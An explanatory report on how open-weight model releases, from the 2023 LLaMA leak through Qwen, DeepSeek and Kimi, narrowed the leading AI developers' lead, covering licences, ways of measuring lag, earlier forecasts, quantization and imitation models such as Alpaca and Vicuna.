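# How open-weight AI releases narrowed the leaders' advantage, from the Llama leak to Qwen and DeepSeek

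## What open weights are and how a lead is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download in the form of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through an app or a programming interface (API). The best-known closed models are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The best-known open-weight models are Meta's Llama and three Chinese families: Alibaba's Qwen, the DeepSeek models and Moonshot AI's Kimi.

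Since 2023 these companies and others have published the weights of many strong language models. The releases matter for competition because a developer who is behind can start from a rival's finished model instead of building one from nothing. Over the same period, the leading company's advantage has shrunk. It is hard to tell how much of this the releases caused, partly because people use the word "gap" for several different distances.

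### Weights, training and copies

A language model is, in effect, a very long formula that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The weights, or parameters, are the constants in that formula. A published model is a set of files holding those constants, usually hosted on Hugging Face, which free programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp can run. Once other people have copies, the developer has no practical way to take the model back.

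Pretraining comes first and usually costs the most. The developer starts with random weights and feeds the model enormous amounts of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

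A model fresh from pretraining is good at continuing text but bad at following requests. Developers fix this with post-training. They show the model examples of good answers, then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, such as writing code that passes its tests. Post-training can bring large gains even when the pretraining stays the same. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes that model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, with much more computing power spent on post-training. On the company's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

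Kimi K3 is the base in this case, meaning the existing model from which further training starts. Moonshot AI used its own base, but with open weights anyone else may start from it too. A derivative is a published model made by training another model further or altering its weights.

A developer can also borrow from another model through distillation, which means training a model on the other's outputs. DeepSeek combined distillation with building on another developer's base model in January 2025, when it released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B alongside its reasoning model R1. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek started with a Qwen model from Alibaba and trained it further on text that R1 had produced. Building on a base model requires its weights, whereas distillation requires only outputs, which a closed model's API also supplies. A developer can therefore catch up by distilling a closed model,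 without any help from open weights.

Many of the largest recent open-weight models use a design called a mixture of experts. The model contains many smaller networks, the "experts", and a routing component picks a few of them to process each token. Such a model therefore has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, reports that Amazon's model has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. Some model names include both figures, as in Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active.

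The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, since any expert may be needed for the next token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. At one byte per parameter, they take up 816 gigabytes, and Meta runs the model on two linked Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each. The active count roughly determines how much arithmetic each token requires, and so how fast and cheap the model is to run. By that measure, Ergo is lighter than the largest Llama 2 of 2023, which used all 70 billion of its parameters on every token. A model's headline size is a poor guide to cost or ability unless the reader knows which count it refers to.

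### Open weights, open source and licences

Companies and newspapers often call downloadable models "open source", but most are not. Publishing a program's source code lets others rebuild the program. The equivalent for a model would be publishing the training data and training code that produced its weights. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, reserves "open source" for releases that include weights, data and code, such as the OLMo models from the American institute Ai2. Lambert classifies Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as open weights. Some releases fall in between. NVIDIA, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

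Fully open releases are rare among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, and none included the account of training data that the definition requires. Someone who downloads one of these models can use and change it, but cannot reproduce its training.

Every release also comes with a licence, and licences differ in what they let a rival do. The two common permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software. They let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the model provided they keep the licence notice. DeepSeek has used MIT, and Alibaba and OpenAI have used Apache 2.0 for open models.

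Other developers write custom licences, and Lambert sorts their extra conditions by type. Revenue limits require companies above some threshold to negotiate a separate agreement. Branding duties require a product to display the name of the model it uses, or a derivative model to include that name in its own. Use restrictions forbid listed purposes, generally through an acceptable-use policy. It is uncertain how much force these conditions have. Lambert remarks that the branding duties have mostly not stuck and that courts have tested few of these terms.

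Revenue limits can be less restrictive than they look for a small developer choosing a model to build on. In two recent licences, those of Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, the limit is aimed at companies that sell access to the model, and it starts at $20 million in revenue. Licence terms can also change between a company's releases, so it is safer to speak of a model's licence than of a company's. Google attached use restrictions to the first three generations of its Gemma models, then released the fourth under Apache 2.0.

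### Three different gaps

Researchers measure who is ahead using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. No single benchmark covers everything a model can do, so Epoch AI combines more than fifty of them into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached at a given date. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers do not always release their strongest models, and when they hold one back, their measured lead is smaller than their real one.

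The open–closed gap is the difference between the best closed model and the best open-weight model, whoever made them. On Epoch AI's index, it averaged about four months from January to late May 2026.

The leader's margin over its nearest rivals is a separate measure, and it can disappear even if no open model comes near the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI found that 17 models held the top place between then and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

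These figures track individual models, and a company's new model can replace its old one at the top. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98. OpenAI therefore led for at least 194 days, about twice as long as either model's figure suggests. Epoch AI also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, including some too small to be statistically meaningful, which makes turnover look faster than it was. Even with both corrections, no one has come close to matching GPT-4's year in the lead.

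In this report, a near-leader is a developer close behind the frontier with the means to compete for it, and a laggard is one whose best model is clearly behind the frontier. Either may publish a trailing model, which is weaker than the developer's own best model or weaker than the frontier.

The gap between the United States and China is distinct from the open–closed gap, though newspapers often treat them as the same. At present the two nearly coincide because, as Epoch AI points out, almost all leading Chinese models have open weights, while American models at the frontier are closed. But this depends on which models each company chooses to release. Alibaba keeps some of its largest Qwen models closed, and OpenAI, Meta and Amazon have all released open weights. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), from the team that runs the WeirdML coding benchmark, measured the open–closed gap twice,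 once with all open models and once with only Chinese ones. The results were basically the same from Llama 3.1 in July 2024 onward, but before that, Chinese open models were notably further behind than open models in general.

### Lag

Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model reaching it. Suppose that on 1 March 2025 a closed model scores 60 on some test, higher than any model before it. On 1 July another closed model raises the record to 75. On 1 September an open-weight model reaches 60, the first open one to do so. The lag at a score of 60 is six months. Written as a formula, following yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it is

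lag = D − T

where D is the release date of the open model and T the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score or a higher one.

On 1 September, the lag at a score of 75 can't be measured yet, because a closed model reached that score on 1 July and no open model has matched it. If an open model reaches 75 on 1 February 2026, the lag will be seven months. The WeirdML team therefore dates each lag to the day an open model ended it. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, reached several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had first reached on 12 September 2024, and the team records this as a lag of 4.3 months as of January 2025. This figure covers a past gap, and estimating when open models will match today's best closed model requires a forecast.

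Small changes in the rule can change the answer considerably. For each day, Epoch AI finds the most recent date on which the frontier was no better than that day's best open model. With the invented dates, the best open model stands at 60 on 1 September and the frontier stood at 60 until the end of June, so Epoch AI's method gives two months, where the formula gave six. Both are correct. The formula measures how long only closed models had reached a given score, while Epoch AI's method measures how out of date the best open model is on a given day.

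The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI resamples them many times to see how firm each ranking is. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of those resamplings, which is generous to the open model. If Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag would rise from four months to six. Published lags are comparable only if they follow the same rule, and many do not.

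A lag in months also doesn't show how far apart the models are in ability. In the invented example, the open model of 1 September has a lag of six months and scores 15 points below the record. An open model four months behind trails by four points if closed models improve by one point a month, and by eight if they improve by two. Months are better for judging how long a company can charge for something that nobody offers for free. Points are better for judging what the best closed models can do that open ones cannot, though a point on a composite index has no plain meaning outside that index.

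### The main releases

The months below are those in which the weights came out. The dates up to Kimi K3 come from Lambert, and those for the last two American entries come from the announcements by Meta and by Amazon (2026). Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro with a promise to release the weights by 4 November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release on 5 November. LLaMA is the only model listed that reached the wider public through a leak.

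| Weights released | Model | Developer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | United States |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | United States |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | France |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | United States |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | China |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | China |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China |
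| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | China |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | China |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | United States |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta | United States |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Amazon | United States |

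## Expectations before 2023 that leading developers would keep their weights closed

The best-known writing on AI competition from before 2019 hardly mentions trained weights. It is about a machine far more capable than any language model of the time, how far ahead the first project to build one would be, and whether rivals could copy the work. The narrower expectation that leading companies would sell access to their models and keep the weights came later, mostly from watching OpenAI.

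### How long a leader could stay ahead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter to whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. His answer depends on how long machines take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, lists three cases: a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one that could be over in minutes.

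Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before the runner-up has started. If it lasts twenty years at an even pace, six months is a fortieth of the distance, and several projects advance more or less together. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could produce either outcome. The argument includes no forecast that the leader would keep its weights secret.

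Some readers doubted that any project would get so far ahead. Commenting on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that even a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would command only a modest fraction of the world's output. Without very rapid changes in capability, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

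By 2019 this had become a recognised position. Kokotajlo (2019), who disagreed with it, paraphrased it as a prediction of continuous growth across many projects, with rivals "only slightly less powerful" than the frontrunner. That fairly describes the top of the market since 2024. But in the paraphrase, technology spreads through trade and theft, which do not include a company publishing its own weights.

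### Whether AI projects could share what they had learned

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left everything else behind. Yudkowsky thought it might, while Hanson expected many systems to advance together by exchanging improvements. Their disagreement raised the question of whether one AI could use what another had learned.

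In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky argued that it would be hard for one AI system to use what another had learned. AI programs of the time had little in common in their design, and nobody bought ready-made "cognitive content", meaning knowledge a program had already worked out, to plug into a new system. Even two copies of the same program would end up with thoughts written in different languages if each formed its own concept of an apple and built further ideas on it. It was usually easier to redo the learning from raw examples, and cheaper computing would make that easier still. Yudkowsky allowed an exception for closely related systems designed to exchange what they learned.

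Hanson replied three days later, in a post called *Shared AI Wins*, that variety is normal in a young technology. Early cars, for example, ran on steam as well as petrol. Once people find out what works, designs converge, and those who stick with odd standards fall behind. He thought that an AI would need a lot of accumulated content, and that loners starting from scratch would rarely beat groups that shared enough standards to build on each other's improvements.

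A published base model is very nearly the off-the-shelf content that Yudkowsky could not find in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scored the debate about fifteen years later, calls Hanson the clear winner on this point. By then, almost everyone had settled on neural networks, and mostly on one design, the transformer. Developers routinely reused parts of one trained model in another, and could sometimes merge two related models just by averaging their weights.

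Several commenters on that review would have scored it the other way. They objected that averaging works only when the models share a starting point and early training, which most large language models do not, and that developers mostly retrain from scratch and throw the old model away. Both sides have a point, because two operations are involved. Combining what two separately trained models know is still awkward, much as Yudkowsky expected, but open weights allow people to copy one model whole and train it further, which requires no translation.

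Hanson was right about convergence, which matters because a laggard can easily use a rival's model only if both use common tools and designs. But the debate was about what AI systems could technically exchange, and neither man predicted whether a company would give its best model away.

### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom came closer to that question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; journal publication 2017). Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented their research at conferences and gave away some of their software, and Bostrom described the field as highly but not maximally open.

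Economists have a standard reason to expect less of this. A company that cannot stop others from using its ideas earns less from them, and so has less reason to invest. Bostrom granted the point but listed several incentives that survive:

- **Absorptive capacity.** A company that does original research builds the skill to understand and use other people's.
- **A head start.** Copying takes time and effort, so the originator has a brief monopoly even on an idea that is free to all.
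- **Complementary assets.** The originator may own something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's examples are a mining company whose new technique opens up its own ore deposits, and a software firm that gives away a program to sell consulting and support.
- **Skill-signalling.** Researchers want to publish because it builds their reputations, so an employer that allows it can hire better people.

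Some of these explanations apply to trained weights better than others. Absorptive capacity gives a company a reason to do research even when the results are freely available, but not a reason to publish them. A company that releases its weights keeps almost no head start, because a rival with the right hardware can run the model the same day. Complementary assets and skill-signalling apply well to weights, and neither requires the company to be in the lead.

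Bostrom argued that if every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them can then work near the state of the art, and the leader's margin shrinks. He worried that a leader with a small margin might forgo safety measures. If making an advanced AI controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished, a leader eight months ahead can do the work and still be first, but one four months ahead must skip it or give up the lead. If a safety method made the AI a hundred times slower, only a developer with a large lead could use it for a while and stay ahead.

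Openness also changes who can compete. Bostrom gave a small model of this, and called it too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher comes upon any given one at a rate of r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has found all of them with probability

(1 − e^(−ry))^k

For a team of n researchers the rate is n times higher, so the probability is (1 − e^(−rny))^k. If ry = 0.1, a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any one idea, and a team of ten has about a 63% chance. If five ideas are missing, the team is about 13,000 times as likely to find them all, but if other people have already published four of them, it is only 6.6 times as likely to find the fifth. Sharing ideas helps small groups most, though it doesn't reduce an advantage in computing power.

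Someone who downloads a model's weights receives the result of the developer's computation and data along with the ideas. Bostrom's argument that openness tightens the race therefore applies more strongly to open weights than to the source code he had in mind, at least when the model is close to the frontier. Bostrom did not draw this conclusion, and his argument concerns openness across the field, not specifically among developers who are behind.

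Bostrom also considered a project that starts open and closes later. If the critical stage is far off, early results will have spread widely by then, so publishing them does little to reduce the eventual leader's advantage. The project can benefit from openness and still close before the critical stage. But because it can reverse its policy, early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share advanced AI, and fear of a monopoly was one of the main reasons for wanting openness. Bostrom presented this as an option rather than a prediction, but it describes OpenAI's next few years fairly well.

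Others in AI safety also tried to decide what to share and what to hold back. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) considered papers and data fairly safe to publish, since it is hard to rebuild a working system from them. Krakovna thought that releasing all the code needed to run a human-level AI would be extremely unsafe, but that releasing none was impractical, because researchers want recognition and want others to be able to reproduce their results. Krakovna also divided the material into papers, data and code, and did not list weights separately.

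### OpenAI stops publishing its best weights

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. According to the Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, it first aimed to serve the public by sharing its discoveries openly and charging no royalties for them. Co-founder Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would hold all the power.

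Doubts about this arose early inside the company. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published eight years later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He read the "open" in OpenAI's name as a promise that everyone would benefit from the results, which did not require sharing the science.

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI publicly stated that it published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing work on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Clark (2018), who represented OpenAI at a congressional hearing that month, attached the Charter to written testimony. Willison compared successive versions of OpenAI's mission statement and found that the 2018 version dropped the wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities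 along the way". The Charter is the clearest forecast before 2023 by a leading developer that it would become more closed, but it concerned only OpenAI and gave safety as the reason.

The first test of withholding weights was GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a much smaller version, saying that people could use the full one to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the full model, which made OpenAI's delay moot. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full weights.

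OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and in June 2020 OpenAI began offering it through an API. It gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, few organisations could have run such a large model anyway, and OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused an API but could not recall weights. Only the last is the kind of concern the Charter had named. OpenAI listed revenue first, and revenue has remained a reason to keep weights closed whether or not a particular model is dangerous.

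In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, described this emerging practice and recommended it generally. Under this approach, a developer lets people use a model without handing it over, usually through a cloud service. The developer limits what users can do with the model and prevents them from getting round those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Publishing the weights makes such prevention impossible, since anyone who has them can train the restrictions away. Shevlane's argument gives a careful leader good reason to keep its weights closed, but it would not persuade a rival that judges the risks to be small or stands to gain from publishing.

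Google's record was more mixed. It published the weights of BERT in 2018 and T5 in 2019, both widely used language models, but kept those of PaLM, its largest language model of 2022, private. Its sister company DeepMind also kept the weights of Gopher and Chinchilla private. At the end of 2022, the leading companies were still releasing the weights of some models, but not of their best ones.

### Open models before LLaMA

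Other groups set out to release models like those the leaders withheld. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective formed online in 2020, began by trying to reproduce GPT-3. Larger models followed in 2022 from a company, an international research project and a university.

| Released | Model | Developer | Parameters | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | Anyone |
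| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | Anyone |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | Researchers, on request |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | Anyone, with restrictions on use |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 130 billion | Researchers, on application |

EleutherAI was limited by a lack of computing power. It relied on donated hardware, and its largest model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. BigScience, which the company Hugging Face coordinated, brought together more than a thousand researchers and trained BLOOM on text in 46 human languages, using a French public supercomputer. The Tsinghua group worked with Zhipu AI, the company that later released GLM-5, and trained its model in both Chinese and English.

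Meta's OPT-175B looks most like the later open-weight releases. Meta could afford to compete at the frontier but did not have the best language model. It built a close equivalent of GPT-3, reported roughly similar performance, and said the release would let researchers study a kind of model they had been unable to examine. But OPT-175B came out two years after GPT-3, and its licence ruled out commercial use. Anyone could download the smaller OPT models, but OPT-175B, the largest, was not open-weight in the sense used here.

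Given this record, it was reasonable in December 2022 to expect that open models would come from volunteers, universities and corporate research departments, and would stay about two years behind the leaders. None of these projects seriously threatened OpenAI's business.

### How well the expectation held

On the leaders themselves it has held up. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published no weights for their strongest models.

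The surprise came from the companies just behind the leaders. None of the writings above forecast that these well-funded companies would spend heavily on strong models and then let anyone download them, rivals included. Bostrom identified most of the relevant considerations, including complementary assets, the recruiting advantage and the tighter race that would follow. But the paper was about whether openness is good for the world, and Bostrom expressly set aside the tactical advantages it might bring to a particular developer. Hanson saw that groups that build on shared work tend to beat those that start alone, but didn't ask who would pay for the expensive part and then give it away. Other people may well have predicted it in less prominent places, since software companies had long given programs away to weaken a rival or sell something else.

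Much of the earlier discussion treated openness as a choice made by the leading project or as a condition of the whole field. A leader that keeps its weights closed prevents rivals from copying its model, but it can't stop the company in third place from publishing one nearly as good.

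## The 2023 Llama leak and the first models built on it

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four pretrained models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters and no post-training for conversation. The terms in Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) were much like those for OPT-175B the year before. The licence prohibited commercial use, and Meta would grant access to the weights case by case to applicants from universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and industrial laboratories.

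Approved applicants received copies of the model's files. On Friday 3 March, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to them. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the leak made LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

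Meta did not deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users also posted the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown requests.

In a letter that June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have expected the model to spread (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. They also acknowledged that concentrating AI expertise in a few firms could stifle competition.

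### Small models trained on a lot of text

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) compared the four models with the best-known closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Natural Questions tests factual recall, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. All scores are percentages, and a dash means the comparison has no figure.

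| Model | Parameters | MMLU | Natural Questions (64 worked examples given) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 43.9 | 29.9 | – |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 67.5 | 35.5 | – |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 69.3 | 39.6 | 56.5 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 35.1 | 26.1 | 11.0 |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 46.9 | 31.9 | 17.8 |
| LLaMA | 33 billion | 57.8 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 63.4 | 39.9 | 50.9 |

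The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth as many parameters. The largest LLaMA roughly matched Chinchilla and PaLM but trailed them by a few points on MMLU, perhaps because Meta had used fewer books and academic papers in training.

Even so, LLaMA trailed the leading models. GPT-3 dated from 2020, and Chinchilla and PaLM from 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the leak. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives its MMLU score as 86.4, 23 points above the best LLaMA. All these scores are historical and don't measure how far behind open models are today.

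Meta got so much out of small models by training them on an unusually large amount of text. DeepMind researchers had earlier estimated that, to make the best use of a fixed amount of training compute, a model with 10 billion parameters should be trained on about 200 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Meta trained its two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and its two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. The smallest was trained on about 150 tokens per parameter, and Touvron and colleagues report that a model of this size was still improving at that point.

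This way of training uses more computation than a bigger model would have needed to reach the same score. But a smaller model is cheaper to run, and people who download a model pay only for running it. Training the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA took about 1.02 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour on one of the specialised chips used for AI), compared with the 809,000 that Touvron and colleagues give for OPT-175B. Yet OPT-175B takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which outsiders lacked the hardware to run, while the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fitted on a single data-centre GPU.

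### llama.cpp and 4-bit quantization

Most people did not own a data-centre GPU. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, a free program meant to run LLaMA on an Apple laptop. It relied on quantization, storing each weight with fewer digits.

The "7-billion" model actually has 6.7 billion weights. Normally each takes up 16 bits, and there are 8 bits in a byte, so the model needs

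6.7 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 13.4 gigabytes

of memory. At 4 bits per weight it needs a quarter of that, about 3.4 gigabytes. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the program divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If the step size in a block is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 2 steps, and the program reads it back as 0.2. Storing the scales brings the average to about 4.5 bits per weight, or 3.8 gigabytes in all. The documentation page llama.cpp's *quantize* lists 13 gigabytes before and 3.9 after. For the 65-billion model, the figures are 120 and 38.5.

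Rounding the weights to 4 bits does surprisingly little harm. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In llama.cpp's figures, 4-bit storage raised it from 5.91 to 6.16 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 5.25 to 5.39 for the 13-billion-parameter one. The 4-bit 13-billion model was clearly better than the 7-billion model at full precision, and needed about 60% of the memory.

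Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described running the 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop the day llama.cpp came out, and the 13-billion-parameter model the next morning. He had expected to wait several more years to run anything like GPT-3 at home. Other people soon got the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, and on a Pixel 6 phone. Both were too slow to be practical at first, taking about ten seconds per token on the Raspberry Pi and 26 on the phone.

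### Alpaca and Vicuna

The leaked models did not behave like ChatGPT. On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Alpaca* how cheaply someone could change that. They took 175 human-written instructions with answers and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with samples of them to generate more in the same style. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500 in API fees. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight GPUs, which cost less than $100.

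Training Alpaca took 24 GPU-hours, starting from a base model that had taken Meta about 82,000. Alpaca combined Meta's weights with distillation from a closed OpenAI model.

Five of the students compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test used one-off requests, such as writing an email, and the team acknowledged that it was limited in scale and variety. Alpaca also made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma had replaced it in 1974. The team published its data and method but held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. It forbade commercial use, partly because LLaMA's licence did and partly because OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

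Vicuna followed on 30 March, from a group at several universities. Its makers trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted on ShareGPT. Training cost about $300. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that the model reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, a figure that spread widely. The team got it by putting 80 questions to both chatbots and having GPT-4 mark each answer out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638, 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

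The team itself called this test "fun and non-scientific", and the results support that description. GPT-4 scored the answers in pairs, and Vicuna's total ranged from 638 to 704 depending on which model it was compared with. That 66-point range is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

Vicuna did less well on fixed tests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, a follow-up paper from the Vicuna project, reports that Vicuna-13B scored 52.1 on MMLU, compared with 70.0 for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the free ChatGPT. Meta had measured the unmodified base model at 46.9, so the extra training closed less than a quarter of the gap. Vicuna remained noticeably weaker at reasoning, mathematics and coding.

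### The "no moat" memo

In early April a Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) named as Luke Sernau, circulated an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, or lasting defence against competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it.

Sernau based his case on how fast and cheap the work just described was. He wrote that outsiders were doing things "with $100 and 13B params" that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. Much of the saving came from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a way to train a model further without changing most of its weights. The smallest LLaMA contains grids of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, almost 16.8 million numbers each. LoRA keeps the weights in such a grid fixed and adds the product of two thin grids, for example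 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Only the thin grids need training, and together they hold about 65,500 numbers, 1/256 as many as the full grid.

People could share these small additions separately and combine them. Sernau expected the improvements to accumulate until they outweighed a large model's head start. He also argued that a company that retrained a giant model from scratch would lose the improvements made to the old one, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

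Sernau thought the clear winner was Meta, which had obtained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Because people were building on Meta's design, Meta could put their improvements straight into its products. Sernau wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models to try to gain the same advantage.

Sernau was right that post-training had become cheap and that outsiders would improve a published model for free. The forecast that small models would win through faster iteration has not held up. Companies with large budgets train the strongest open-weight models of 2026, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Sernau also expected open models to eventually eclipse Google and OpenAI, and they have not. The argument depended on cheap improvements making up for a weaker base model, which researchers tested directly within weeks.

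### Copying style and copying ability

The memo's evidence included Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley that users liked at least as well as ChatGPT in more than half of comparisons. Koala's makers later wrote the best-known rebuttal, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They trained a series of models to imitate ChatGPT, varying the base model and the amount of ChatGPT text. The base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The ChatGPT text ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations people had shared online.

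The researchers then asked 71 crowd workers to compare answers to 255 new requests, without telling them which answers came from ChatGPT. The workers judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, which seemed to support Sernau's claim.

Tests with definite answers contradicted it. Training on general ChatGPT conversations brought no improvement over the base on any benchmark the team used, and sometimes made the model worse. The clearest figures are for Natural Questions, this time without worked examples, where ChatGPT scored 31:

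| Further training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The imitation models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation 81%, and ChatGPT itself, asked a second time, 83%. Imitation training also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers who lacked expert knowledge or the time to check facts mistook confident, tidy answers for correct ones. GPT-4 showed the same tendency when it judged answers, which also casts doubt on Vicuna's 90% figure.

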